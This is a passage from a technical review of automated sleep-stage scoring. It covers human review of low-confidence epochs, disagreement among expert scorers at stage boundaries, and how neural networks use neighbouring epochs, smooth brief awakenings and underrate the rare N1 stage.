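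Oks, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in sleep medicine*, published the updated position in November 2025. AI, they wrote, must be "a partner to, and not a replacement for," human oversight by clinicians. The academy supports its responsible use, provided that sleep centres and developers:

- overcome the difficulties of clinical validation;
- ensure that the software stays accurate after implementation;
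- choose tools that are clinically relevant and easy to use;
- uphold standards of safety, appropriateness and transparency.

The demand for continuing accuracy goes further than the 2020 text, which focused on testing before and during adoption. This matters because a program that did well at first could do worse after a laboratory changes its equipment or starts to see different patients. Oks and colleagues also expect new court decisions to change the legal risks for clinicians, hospitals and sleep centres, so who answers for an error is partly a legal question.

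Clinicians made the same demand in *Clinicians’ perspectives on machine learning for obstructive sleep apnoea detection*, an interview study. They called clinical oversight non-negotiable, particularly for patients with complicated histories or several conditions. The interviews were about detecting apnoea, but the reasoning also applies to sleep staging, because a diagnosis depends on the patient's history, which the recording does not contain. This is a good argument for having a doctor interpret the results, but a weaker one for having a person recheck the stage of every epoch.

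### People should check only the doubtful epochs

Bechny and colleagues point out that a reviewer who does not know where the problems are may need as long as someone scoring the night from scratch. The reviewer would spend most of that time on epochs that the program had scored correctly. Researchers therefore propose selective review, in which people check only the epochs where the program gives no stage a clearly higher probability than the others.

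Sleep scoring software can flag its less reliable decisions for expert review without using a neural network. Liang, Shih and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a human-computer collaborative sleep scoring system for polysomnography recordings*, built a program that followed the AASM rules and then rated the reliability of each decision based on the signs in the recording and the type of stage change. Experts would rescore only the epochs with a low rating.

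The proposal looks especially promising for boundary errors, because Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues found that transition epochs were much more common among SleepTransformer's low-confidence epochs than among the rest. In *aSAGA*, Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2023) call the doubtful stretches "gray areas". The 40% of epochs they flagged as least certain contained over 80% of the program's disagreements with the majority of human scorers.

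Researchers propose checking very different shares of each recording. *DeepSleepNet-Lite* (2021) proposes 5%, an average of 54 epochs. Bechny and colleagues needed between 19% and 29%, depending on the test recordings, to bring kappa to 0.90. If a program scores 20% of epochs wrongly, a reviewer who checks only 5% of all epochs can correct at most a quarter of the errors. The larger figures come from a simulation that replaced the program's stage in each flagged epoch with the one a physician had originally given. A real reviewer, who sees the program's answer first, may not give the same stage.

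Heremans, Seedat and colleagues (2023) reported in *U-PASS* that accuracy rose from 75% to 85% in elderly people with sleep apnoea, but better training data contributed to that gain as well as an expert's corrections. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), a study of people with Parkinson's disease and a related sleep disorder, suggests that low model confidence could also be used to flag whole recordings for review.

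Most of these researchers work at universities. Bechny and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest, though their project was part of a European programme called Sleep Physician Assistant System. One of Rusanen's co-authors had received fees from several companies in the sleep field and sat on a Philips advisory board.

### Which views can go together

Several of these views are compatible, and some researchers hold more than one. The SleepTransformer paper contains three of them. Its developers use distant epochs to score those near a boundary, attribute one apparent error to the human scorer, and would pass low-confidence epochs to an expert. Bakker and colleagues also tested a program that reads context from the whole night. Human disagreement and network faults can each explain some of the errors, and labels would still be inconsistent even if a network used its context better.

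Even Philips and the AASM disagree less than it may seem. Bakker and colleagues keep the physician who interprets the study, and the AASM's 2020 position allows a centre to consider dropping the technologist's review. They differ on the conditions for dropping that review, and on whether the physician should expect to correct stages. Selective review is also compatible with the AASM's demand for oversight, provided the clinician remains responsible for the whole result, including the epochs nobody reviewed.

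Selective review is harder to justify if the errors reflect disagreement among human scorers. If experts would split evenly over an epoch, sending it to one of them replaces one acceptable answer with another, and the reviewer spends time on the epochs where a second reviewer would be most likely to disagree. Bechny and colleagues can accept this because they want a hypnogram that suits the responsible physician. It is a serious objection for a clinic that wants the same patient to get the same result whoever is on duty. If the network is at fault, a reviewer can correct the error, as long as the program's confidence was low enough to flag it.

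### The questions that divide them

- Does a boundary epoch have a correct stage? Bakker and colleagues would report the probabilities and leave it undecided. Developers who train and test a network against one label per epoch have to assume that the label is mostly right.
- What can context fix? Phyo and colleagues expect fewer errors from networks that learn where transitions occur. The epochs that every network missed in the children's recordings may mark the limit of that approach, and a network that relies heavily on typical sequences might also smooth away real but unusual changes.
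- Do the errors change a patient's care? Bakker, Phyo and Bechny and their colleagues all measured agreement on stages. A program can mislabel many boundary epochs without altering a diagnosis, or mislabel a single one that determines REM latency.
- Can software find its own errors? Selective review depends on it. Bechny and colleagues show a short passage, in one patient's night, where their confidence score was high and the stage still differed from the physician's.
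- What do official tests prove? The AASM's 2020 criterion is performance comparable to the agreement among experts, so a program can meet it and still differ from any particular scorer on many epochs. Independent testing is also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence Models for the Automation of Standard Diagnostics in Sleep Medicine*, a systematic review, found that fewer than 1% of the studies it screened both automated a standard diagnostic method and validated the result on independent data.

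## Is there a correct stage at a boundary?

The AASM rules in principle give every epoch a correct stage, but trained scorers often disagree about epochs near a stage change. This disagreement accounts for much of what accuracy tests count as software error, but not all of it, because programs also mislabel epochs on which experts agree.

### Epochs that hold two stages

Two scorers can agree that a sleeper passed from W to N1 but place the change 5 seconds apart. If they place it at seconds 2 and 7 of a 30-second epoch, both score N1, because N1 fills most of the epoch either way. At seconds 12 and 17, one scores N1 and the other W. Their labels differ only when the middle of an epoch lies between the two moments. Since a change can fall anywhere within an epoch, two scorers who place it d seconds apart (up to 30) give different labels with probability d/30. They disagree at one boundary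 in six if they are 5 seconds apart and at one in three if they are 10 seconds apart.

There is no such moment between N2 and N3. Slow waves often build up gradually, and the 6-second threshold for N3 divides a continuous quantity. If slow waves grow from 3 to 9 seconds per epoch over ten epochs, or 0.6 seconds each time, a scorer who consistently counts 1.5 seconds more than a colleague will reach the threshold two or three epochs earlier. Such differences arise easily. Nikkonen and colleagues suggest that some scorers measure the slow waves one by one while others judge each epoch as a whole. Scorers may also differ over whether to count slow waves with alpha rhythm on top of them.

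### Shorter epochs do not settle it

Shortening the 30-second epoch might help, because fewer epochs would contain two stages. *AnySleep* (Grieger, Raskob and colleagues, 2025) mentions this idea but also cites studies in which shorter epochs increased disagreement between scorers.

Simple arithmetic suggests why scorers disagree about more of a recording when epochs are shorter. Two scorers who place a stage change 5 seconds apart will disagree about a 30-second epoch one time in six, an average of 5 disputed seconds per change. With 5-second epochs, they will always disagree about one epoch, which is again 5 seconds. The disputed time per change stays the same, but shorter epochs reveal many more changes. The scorer in the study by Follin and colleagues marked about eight times as many changes in 5-second epochs as in 30-second epochs. At 5 disputed seconds per change, the disputed share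 of the recording would rise from under 2% to 14%.

Shorter steps capture brief events better. AnySleep, a network that accepts any set of EEG and EOG channels, can output a stage up to 128 times a second. Experts have no agreed standard for scoring at that scale, so Grieger and colleagues compared the output with arousals that experts had marked. Only 7.7% of the marked arousal time overlapped with W when stages were 30 seconds long, compared with 57.7% when steps were about 2 seconds. Below 2 seconds, agreement with the experts' arousals worsened, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of noise. Even at the best settings, AnySleep found about half of the marked arousals, and about half of its detections matched a marked arousal.

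Grieger and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise patients from their patterns of rapid stage changes. It separated people with sleep apnoea, narcolepsy or insomnia from healthy people better with steps of 0.1 to 1 second than with 30-second steps, although the insomnia test had only 9 patients and 16 healthy people. This suggests that the fast output contains useful information about a person, but it does not show that any particular 2-second label is right. The developers of SomnoBot, which offers AnySleep to its users, describe such short-step stages as experimental.

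### How abruptly the brain falls asleep

If the brain switches stages quickly, a boundary could still have a true moment that scorers only approximate. In *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025) found that much of the change in the EEG happens suddenly, although sleep researchers have generally described falling asleep as continuous.

They used EEG from 1,011 people with a mean age of 69. For overlapping 6-second windows, they calculated about 50 features, such as the strength of each frequency band, and treated these as the coordinates of a point. They then measured how far each point was from where the same person's EEG settled during the first ten minutes of sleep, counted from the first continuous minute of N2.

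Averaged over the group, this distance stayed nearly level until about ten minutes before sleep onset, then dropped steeply in the last few minutes. The curve closely fitted a fold bifurcation, a mathematical model of a system whose resting state disappears as conditions slowly change. A ball in a hollow that gradually becomes shallower hardly moves until the hollow is gone, then rolls away. When Li and colleagues moved the supposed sleep onset to halfway through the time each person took to fall asleep, the pattern vanished, so their choice of end point did not create it.

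In the averaged curve, the tipping point came 4.5 minutes before sleep onset, when 94% of the participants were still in W by the AASM rules. The researchers also fitted individual curves for 603 people who stayed asleep afterwards. Their tipping points came an average of 2.15 minutes before onset (standard deviation 2.56 minutes) and fell in W for 71% of people, in N1 for 16% and in N2 for 13%. In a second group of 36 younger adults recorded over 267 nights, the tipping point fell in W on only 31% of nights and in N1 on 69%.

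There may be an abrupt change, but none of the AASM boundaries marks it consistently. Its timing also depends on where the electrodes are. The tipping point came about 2.25 minutes before sleep onset at the back of the head and 1.35 minutes before it at the front, a difference of nearly two epochs.

Li and colleagues did not test the bifurcation against other models, and they studied only ordinary sleep onset at night, so their result does not cover N2, N3 or REM sleep. Even a precise tipping point would not show that a scorer's label was wrong, because the AASM defines W and N1 by visible signs such as the alpha rhythm. Under those rules, a scorer can correctly score several epochs as W after the brain has tipped towards sleep.

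### Ten scorers and fifty nights

In the Sleep Revolution study, Nikkonen and colleagues measured how far people agree when they apply the same rules. They recorded 50 people in Iceland, most of them at risk of sleep apnoea, insomnia or restless legs. Ten experienced scorers from seven centres in Europe and Australia each scored all 50 nights with the same software and version of the AASM rules. Overall kappa was 0.71, and all ten agreed on 48% of epochs.

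| Stage | Kappa, this stage against all others | Average scorer's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.76 | 86.3% |
| N1 | 0.41 | 65.6% |
| N2 | 0.67 | 86.0% |
| N3 | 0.74 | 88.8% |
| REM | 0.86 | 91.7% |

All ten scorers chose N1 on only 141 epochs, about 4% of those that the majority scored as N1. In the other stages, the scorers were unanimous on around half of the epochs. Spells of N1 are usually short, so many N1 epochs lie next to a stage change. Nikkonen and colleagues thought this could explain some, but not all, of the low agreement. They also noted that about 10% of people show no alpha rhythm when they close their eyes, which removes the clearest sign of the change from W to N1.

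Agreement was lower on nights with more stage changes. In the example nights, it dropped at each change and usually became unanimous again during long runs of one stage. Agreement was also lower on nights with many breathing events. These effects overlap because breathing events cause arousals, and arousals change the stage.

However, misplaced boundaries alone cannot produce this much disagreement. Pairs of scorers disagreed on 20.9% of epochs on average. In Vallat and Walker's 585 nights, the stage changed at about 11% of epochs. At that rate, two scorers who agreed on which changes took place would have to place each one an average of 57 seconds apart, or about two epochs, to disagree that often. A gap that long is implausible for a sharp change such as a sudden awakening.

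Nikkonen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing how often stages changed with how often scorers disagreed. Scorers clearly disagreed more about N1 and N2 on nights with more changes between those two stages. The link was weak for W and N1, and for N2 and N3. That makes sense for N2 and N3, because there is no clear change for scorers to mark when a sleeper stays near the 20% slow-wave threshold.

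The scorers' habits were another cause of disagreement. The three pairs who worked at the same centre had the three highest pairwise kappas (0.78, 0.79 and 0.85), while the lowest for any pair was 0.58. One scorer matched the majority on 85.7% of N1 epochs but only 76.3% of N2 epochs. Another, who generally agreed well with the others, matched it on 64.5% of W epochs. Joint training could reduce these differences because they come from how people read the rules, but it could not do the same for disagreement over truly ambiguous signals.

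Nikkonen's scorers may even have agreed more than they would have if they had worked independently. Rusanen and colleagues used 50 home recordings from the same project, scored by ten technologists from the same seven centres. They report that each technologist first ran the software's automatic analysis and then corrected it. If Nikkonen's scorers did the same, they all started from the same automatic scoring.

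### From votes to probabilities

In *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* (2023), Anderer, Ross and colleagues, most of them at Philips, describe an epoch on which 12 scorers disagreed. A 76-year-old man with sleep apnoea was falling asleep when a spell of shallow breathing caused an arousal. Seven scorers chose N2, four chose N1 and one chose W. A majority vote records only N2, whereas a hypnodensity keeps all three stages, with probabilities of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. The scorers were unanimous on 6 of the 50 epochs around this man's sleep onset (12%), compared with 38% of epochs in the rest of the night.

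Bakker and colleagues measured unanimity in three collections with 95 recordings in all. It was 46% with 6 scorers, 38% with 9 and 32% with 12. A simple formula fitted the decline almost exactly:

share of epochs with full agreement ≈ 98% × n^(−0.44), where n is the number of scorers

The formula gives 72% for 2 scorers and 24% for 24 scorers, and the team concluded from this that ambiguity is the norm in sleep staging. For 10 scorers it gives 36%, well below the 48% in the Sleep Revolution study. A shared automatic draft could explain that gap, but so could differences between the patients.

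Full agreement is a strict test, though, and the formula's result falls towards zero as scorers are added. With 100 scorers it gives 13%, and with enough scorers almost no epoch would count as clear. Some of the decline must come from careless mistakes. If each of 12 scorers independently mislabelled 2% of clear epochs, at least one of them would dissent on 1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 21% of those epochs. A single dissent is therefore weak evidence that an epoch is ambiguous.

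Better evidence comes from a study by Younes, Raneri and Hanly, which Bakker and colleagues summarise. Two experienced technologists each scored 56 recordings, revised their own scoring months later, and then edited the same automatic scoring. The six versions matched on 66% of epochs. Younes and colleagues attributed 82% of the disagreements to equivocal epochs, and only a few to errors or a scorer's consistent bias. Equivocal epochs made up 28% of the average recording, but ranged from 3% to 76%. Differences between centres can't explain why the same expert changes stage on a second reading or accepts the software's different choice.

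Software can estimate how a panel's votes would divide. Philips trained Somnolyzer on 588 nights, most of which three experts had scored, and Bakker and colleagues compared its probabilities with the panels' votes. The intra-class correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.91 in all three collections, but 0.72 to 0.74 for N1. This is good evidence that a program can identify epochs that scorers will disagree on, at least in recordings like these.

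Bakker and colleagues also report that at least one expert agreed with Somnolyzer's stage on 98% to 99% of epochs. This test is lenient, because adding scorers to a panel can add acceptable answers but never remove any. For the falling-asleep epoch with 12 scorers, W, N1 and N2 would all have counted as correct. On the same test, the human scorers had kappas of 0.90 to 0.96, against 0.96 to 0.99 for the software.

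The program's apparent accuracy on N3 also depended on the panel. Against one panel, Somnolyzer found 92% of the N3 epochs, but only 60% of its N3 labels matched the majority's. Against another, it found 66% of the N3 epochs, and 92% of its N3 labels matched. Bakker and colleagues attribute most of this reversal to the scorers, because the software was the same each time, though the patients and recording equipment also differed.

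### Training on every scorer's label

Even when several people have scored a recording, developers usually reduce their votes to a majority before training a network on them. Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases*, kept the votes. Suppose that five scorers label an epoch W, W, W, N1 and N2. Here are the possible training targets:

| Target | W | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM |
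|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of votes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

When the network learns from a mixed target like the one in the last row, the penalty is the sum of −ln(p) over all five stages, each weighted by its target value. This sum is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the target. A network trained on the majority target therefore does best by pushing the probability of W towards 1, while one trained on the mixed target is penalized for leaving no probability for N1 and N2.

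Fiorillo and colleagues trained two networks this way on three public collections totalling 150 recordings, each scored by a panel of five or six people. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely each network's probabilities matched the panel's votes. This measure is 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they have no stage in common. Similarity rose for both networks in every collection, by up to 6.4%, and agreement with the majority vote also improved.

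Cosine similarity can be high even when a program ignores some of the scorers. In the example, a program that reported W with a probability of 1 would have a similarity of 0.90 to the votes, despite ignoring two of the five scorers. Comparing the two networks is more informative. In the collection where the scorers agreed least, the network that better matched the majority (an F1 of 81.6% against 75.9%) was worse at matching the spread of votes (0.817 against 0.836). Accuracy against the majority therefore does not guarantee that a program's probabilities reflect how divided the experts were. Fiorillo and colleagues think that a general solution would need much larger and more varied collections scored by several people, which are expensive to make.

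### Errors that ambiguity cannot explain

Disagreement among experts can excuse a program's errors only in the parts of a recording where the experts disagree. *Automated sleep staging algorithms*, a 2022 editorial in *Sleep*, discusses a framework by van Gorp and colleagues that separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the measurements, so more training cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model may reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, adds that aleatoric uncertainty also limits how well humans can predict. So if several experts independently choose the same stage and the program chooses another, the program's error is probably epistemic.

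Van der Plas, Verbraecken and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies*, sorted epochs by whether experts agreed on the stage. They trained a program on nights from ten medical centres, each night scored by one expert, and tested it on 50 nights scored by four to seven experts at one hospital. For each epoch, they ignored any stage with no more than a third of the leading stage's votes. They counted the experts as agreed if one stage was left and as split if two were left. They treated the program's probabilities in much the same way.

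| Experts | Program | Share of epochs | Counted as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | One stage | 63.3% | The experts' stage | 97.8% |
| Agreed | Two possible stages | 19.1% | Either of the program's stages | 95.0% |
| Split | One stage | 4.7% | Either of the experts' stages | 91.5% |
| Split | Two possible stages | 7.8% | The same two stages | 84.9% |

In the other 5% of epochs, either the program or the experts had more than two possible stages.

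The 95.0% is generous because the program had two chances. Its first choice was right on only 71.9% of those epochs. Counting only first choices, the program was wrong on 2.2% of the 63.3% group and 28.1% of the 19.1% group, or about 6.8% of all epochs, even though the experts had largely agreed on both groups. Across the whole test, its stage differed from an individual expert's 17.3% of the time. Each error on an agreed epoch contradicted at least three quarters of the experts who scored that epoch, so these errors made up between 29% and 39% of the program's disagreement with experts, and ambiguity can't excuse them.

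This estimate depends on the definition of agreement. Van der Plas and colleagues count a three-to-one vote as agreement and treat the dissenter as mistaken, whereas Bakker and colleagues would accept the dissenter's stage. Under the second definition, Somnolyzer was clearly wrong on at most 2% of epochs. Its kappa of 0.78 in the largest collection suggests that it missed the majority's stage on about 15%, so at most about one in seven of these errors was on an epoch where no expert agreed with it. The two studies also tested different programs on different patients, so these figures give only a rough range. In both, most errors were on epochs where the experts were at least partly divided, but some were on epochs where all the experts agreed.

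The experts in the Belgian study all worked at the same hospital. Scorers from one centre agree more than scorers from different centres, so some of the stages these experts agreed on may reflect local habit. A program trained on labels from ten centres might reasonably choose a different stage in those cases, which would make the one-third estimate too high.

A program's uncertainty also differs from that of human scorers. Rusanen and colleagues measured both as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, using the votes of ten scorers and the probabilities from their own program. They called an epoch a gray area if the result was above 0.6. In the median recording, 2.4% of epochs were gray areas according to the scorers and 10.3% according to the program. The program's gray areas included 54% to 61% of the scorers', so only about one in seven of the program's gray areas was also a gray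 area for the scorers. Rusanen and colleagues suggest that the program was less certain because they had trained it on standard recordings and tested it on forehead electrodes. If so, much of its uncertainty was epistemic.

Their threshold also excludes the most typical dispute at a boundary, which is between two stages. If five scorers choose N2 and five choose N3, the measure is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, which is below 0.6. Only epochs with votes for at least three stages can qualify, so the low figure of 2.4% does not mean that the scorers found few epochs difficult.

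Without several scorers, researchers often can't tell the two kinds of doubt apart. In *Hypnogram and Hypnodensity Analysis of REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder* (2025), sleep-scoring programs gave probabilities during REM sleep that were more spread out in people with REM sleep behaviour disorder than in people with sleep apnoea. People with the disorder keep muscle tone that normally disappears in REM sleep, so their recordings conflict with one of the signs scorers look for. The researchers couldn't tell whether the spread came from the sleep itself or from a limitation of the programs.

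A direct test at boundaries would sort a program's errors by both the experts' votes and the distance to the nearest stage change. The table from Van der Plas and colleagues uses only the votes, while Vallat and Walker's comparison of stable and transition epochs uses only the distance. Researchers could run the combined test on existing recordings, since Vallat and Walker's 75 nights came from public collections that five people had scored.

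## What neighbouring epochs add, and what they can hide

Some errors on epochs where experts agree come from how a program uses neighbouring epochs. A program that uses too little context cannot reliably choose between stages when 30 seconds of signal fit several, while one that relies heavily on context tends to keep scoring the same stage when the sleeper briefly leaves it.

### Why 30 seconds are often too few

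An N2 epoch with no spindle or K complex looks like N1, and such epochs are common. Phyo and colleagues put the rate of K complexes at about one every 1.0 to 1.7 minutes. If they came at random at that rate, between 61% and 75% of 30-second stretches would contain none. Some of those stretches would contain spindles. For the rest, a scorer needs evidence from neighbouring epochs to decide the stage, which is why the AASM rules let N2 continue until something ends it.

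Neighbouring epochs may contain evidence that the current epoch lacks, such as a spindle half a minute earlier. They also show which stage the sleeper was in, and because stages usually last many epochs, the current epoch is probably in the same stage. But this is only a tendency, and when the surrounding epochs are N2, it favours N2 even if the sleeper has just woken up.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Sleep Staging via Parallel Frequency-Cut Attention*, measured what context is worth by running their network with and without it. One version scored each epoch alone from two EEG channels. The other read a sequence of epochs. They tested both on 5,736 recordings from the Sleep Heart Health Study and 183 from Sleep-EDF, and these are the F1 scores:

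| Stage | Heart Health, single epochs | Heart Health, sequence | Sleep-EDF, single epochs | Sleep-EDF, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| N1 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| N2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| N3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| REM | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Context helped N1 most in both collections, and it clearly helped REM in the larger one. The EEG of these two stages is the hardest to tell from that of N2. Wake and N3 have strong signs of their own, and context helped them little.

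Chen and colleagues report that overall accuracy on the Heart Health recordings rose from 85% without context to 89% with it, but their figures for each stage support a smaller gain. Weighting the share of epochs scored correctly in each stage by how common that stage is gives an overall accuracy of about 86.5% without context and 87.8% with it. The true gain is probably closer to one or two points, much of it in REM.

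### How a network reads a sequence

Phan and colleagues describe a general two-step form that fits all six networks they compared on children's recordings. An epoch encoder, E, turns the signals S of each epoch into a list of numbers x, the epoch's features. A sequence encoder, F, takes the features of L consecutive epochs and returns a new list z for each of them:

x(i) = E(S(i)), for each epoch i from 1 to L

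(z(1), …, z(L)) = F(x(1), …, x(L))

The last layers of the network calculate the five stage probabilities of epoch i from z(i). Unlike x(i), which depends on one epoch, z(i) depends on all L epochs.

In five of the six networks, F is a recurrent network. It moves along the sequence one epoch at a time and carries a summary of what came before. A second copy runs from the end to the beginning:

forward(i) = a function of x(i) and forward(i − 1)

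backward(i) = a function of x(i) and backward(i + 1)

Concatenating the two summaries gives z(i). Because of the backward pass, such a network can label an epoch only after the following ones have been recorded. This is fine when a clinic scores a finished night, but it rules out scoring in real time.

*SWINSleepNet* points to a limit of this arrangement. A sequence encoder makes the output more coherent, but it can only use the features it receives. If the epoch encoder misses a small K complex, the sequence encoder cannot recover it from neighbouring epochs.

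### SleepTransformer, step by step

The sixth network, SleepTransformer, takes one EEG channel as input and uses a transformer for both encoders. The program cuts each 30-second epoch into 29 overlapping two-second windows and measures the signal's strength at 128 frequencies in each, producing a grid of 29 by 128 numbers.

A transformer compares every item in a sequence with every other item at once, a calculation known as attention. From each item it derives three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that item j receives in the new description of item i depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

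w(i, j) = e^(q(i)·k(j) ÷ √d) ÷ sum over all items m of e^(q(i)·k(m) ÷ √d)

new description of i = sum over all items j of w(i, j) × v(j)

Here d is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. Training sets the weights that produce q, k and v.

In an invented example of three epochs, the middle one contains only mixed EEG and the one before it has clear spindles. The middle epoch's match scores are 2 with the epoch before, 1 with itself and 0 with the epoch after. These scores give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the middle epoch's new description comes from the epoch with the spindles. The network adds this new description to the old one and passes the sum through another small layer.

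SleepTransformer makes eight such comparisons in parallel in every layer. Four layers relate the 29 windows of an epoch to one another, and a weighted average reduces them to a single list of 128 numbers, x. Four more layers relate 21 consecutive epochs, or 10.5 minutes, and produce z. Because attention does not account for order, the network adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values that marks each item's position. Training minimises −ln(p) for the expert's stage, averaged over the 21 epochs.

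Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues plotted the attention weights for two short sequences from one sleeper. Where N3 changed to N2, the largest weights were on epochs well away from the boundary, which probably show their stage more clearly. Around N1, the weights were spread widely. The developers think this resembles how people score sleep. Two sequences are weak evidence, and a large attention weight doesn't prove that an epoch changed the output, because each layer also carries forward the description it received.

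Their tests of different network sizes are more informative. On the Sleep Heart Health Study, going from one sequence layer to four raised accuracy from 87.5% to 87.7% and F1 for N1 from 0.42 to 0.46. A single pass over the neighbouring epochs therefore gave nearly all of the benefit, and the extra layers helped mainly with N1.

### Chambon's five neighbours

In the classic experiment on how much context to use, *A deep learning architecture for temporal sleep stage classification*, Chambon, Galtier and colleagues (2017) gave a small network between 0 and 5 neighbouring epochs on each side of the one being scored. They had 61 nights, each from a different person and scored by one expert. Each of five random splits used 41 nights for training, 10 for tuning and 10 for testing. The network computed features for each epoch separately, joined them end to end and passed them to one final layer.

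They measured balanced accuracy, which weights all stages equally, however rare. With two frontal EEG channels, adding one neighbouring epoch on each side clearly raised it, by as much as going from two EEG channels to six. A minute on each side raised it most, and wider context either didn't help or lowered it. With six EEG channels plus eye and chin signals, context added little at any width.

Context improved recognition of N1, N2 and REM, but a wide window slightly worsened it for W and N3. The hypnograms also became smoother, because the network was more likely to give an epoch the same stage as the one before. This brought the rates of change closer to the expert's for most stages, but moved them further away for N3.

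Part of the loss may come from the model's design. With two channels, the final layer needed 1,200 weights for one epoch and 13,200 for eleven, which is a lot to fit with 41 nights of data. A transformer can weight a distant epoch by its content, whereas Chambon's final layer learned a fixed set of weights for each position. That may be why SleepTransformer did best with 21 epochs, about twice the widest window Chambon and colleagues tried.

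They warned that, because of this smoothing, a network that learns typical transitions too well could miss a disorder that shows up as broken sleep. However, they found no particular correlation between how fragmented a person's sleep was and how well their network scored it. But the people in that collection were healthy, so few of them can have had sleep broken by a disorder.

### One waking epoch between two of N2

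The drawback of smoothing is easy to calculate with a hidden Markov model, an older method. The model assumes that one stage follows another with a fixed probability and that each stage makes some signals more likely than others. To score a night, the program picks the sequence of stages for which the product of these probabilities is largest.

Suppose that a sleeper in N2 stays there in the next epoch with probability 0.9 and wakes with probability 0.05, and that a waking sleeper returns to N2 with probability 0.2. The recording shows what may be a one-epoch awakening, with N2 on both sides. The two readings have these transition probabilities:

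N2, N2, N2: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

N2, W, N2: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

The outer epochs are N2 either way, so their signals don't affect the choice. The program scores the middle epoch as W only if its signal is more than 0.81 ÷ 0.01 = 81 times as likely under W as under N2.

That is a demanding test. Suppose a network that scores single epochs, trained on equal numbers of W and N2 epochs, gives the middle epoch a probability of 0.95 for W and 0.05 for N2. The evidence favours W by 19 to 1, but the Markov model still scores the epoch as N2. It would keep the awakening only if the network's probability for W were above 98.8%.

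Longer awakenings pass far more easily, because several epochs share the burden. If a waking sleeper stays awake with probability 0.7, the thresholds are these:

| Length of the awakening | Total evidence needed for W | Evidence needed per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 81 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 2 epochs | 104 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 3 epochs | 134 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 epochs | 172 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The scoring therefore misses brief awakenings but keeps long ones. Epochs in which the sleeper was awake for only part of the time are especially likely to be missed. For example, an epoch with 18 seconds of alpha rhythm and 12 seconds of N2 is W under the scoring rules, but because its signal is mixed, the evidence for W can't be overwhelming.

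For a sleeper whose transition probabilities match the model's, the threshold is right. Most apparent one-epoch awakenings in such a person would be noise, and deleting them raises accuracy. *Rethinking Random Transformers as Adaptive Sequence Smoothers for Sleep Staging* describes quick changes from N2 to W and back as often artefacts or scoring errors. But someone with sleep apnoea might wake from N2 with probability 0.15 and stay in it with probability 0.8, which makes the correct threshold 0.64 ÷ 0.03, or about 21. A model built on healthy sleepers would still use 81, and would delete real awakenings in a person who has more of them.

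Neural sequence encoders have no table of transition probabilities that anyone could inspect or adjust for a patient, but they learn a similar tendency from their training labels. Chambon's smoother hypnograms show the effect. It could also explain the disputed epoch between N3 and N2 that the human scored as N1 and SleepTransformer scored as N3. SleepTransformer's developers blamed the scorer, but a network that smoothed away one-epoch stages would have given the same answer.

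### N1 is rare

Most networks are also biased towards common stages, which works against N1 in particular. In the Sleep Heart Health recordings that Chen and colleagues used, N2 made up 40.9% of epochs and N1 3.7%, a ratio of about 11 to 1. If an epoch's signal fits both stages equally well, a network minimises its training penalty by rating N2 about 11 times as probable as N1. A network judging an epoch on its own should therefore choose N1 only when the signal is more than 11 times as likely under N1 as under N2.

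Since N1 often lies between W and N2, this bias shows up at boundaries. When a sleeper passes from W to N2 through only one or two epochs of N1, the evidence for N1 is too weak to overcome the 11-to-1 handicap. SleepTransformer showed this bias towards the more common stages. Its accuracy on the Heart Health recordings was slightly higher than that of an earlier network, XSleepNet1 (87.7% against 87.5%), but its F1 for N1 was lower (0.46 against 0.51).

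Developers can correct for the rarity of some stages during training. Chambon and colleagues filled every training batch with about equal numbers of epochs from each stage, and Phyo and colleagues gave errors on rare stages more weight. Both methods find more N1, but they can also label other stages as N1. Out of 10,000 epochs in the Heart Health proportions, 4,090 are N2 and 370 are N1. If a rebalanced network mislabels one N2 epoch in ten as N1, it creates 409 false N1 epochs, more than the number of real ones. Chambon and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who can rebalance if the clinic needs to find N1 and keep the original proportions if errors on N1 are not serious.

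### The eye and muscle signs

Many networks use only EEG, partly because developers are designing for home devices. This makes REM sleep harder to score, because the AASM rules define its start by low chin tone and rapid eye movements as well as by the EEG. An EEG-only program has to infer the other two signs from brain waves or neighbouring epochs.

In Chambon's tests, adding eye and chin signals significantly improved performance, and the chin signal mattered most. With all of these signals, a network trained on 12 nights matched one trained on 41 nights with two EEG channels. In the children's recordings, Phan and colleagues averaged the output of their six networks. Adding an eye channel to the EEG raised accuracy from 87.7% to 88.8%. It raised F1 from 0.89 to 0.91 for REM and from 0.62 to 0.65 for N1, but hardly changed it for N3.

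Neighbouring epochs supply some of the same information as eye and muscle signals, which would explain why context helped Chambon's network so little once it had every channel. An EEG-only network may therefore make more errors at transitions than clinical software that uses a full PSG. But missing channels can't be the main cause of the gap in accuracy between stable and transition epochs. YASA uses EEG, eye and muscle signals, along with averages over the surrounding minutes, and was still far less accurate on transition epochs.

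### Networks designed around transitions

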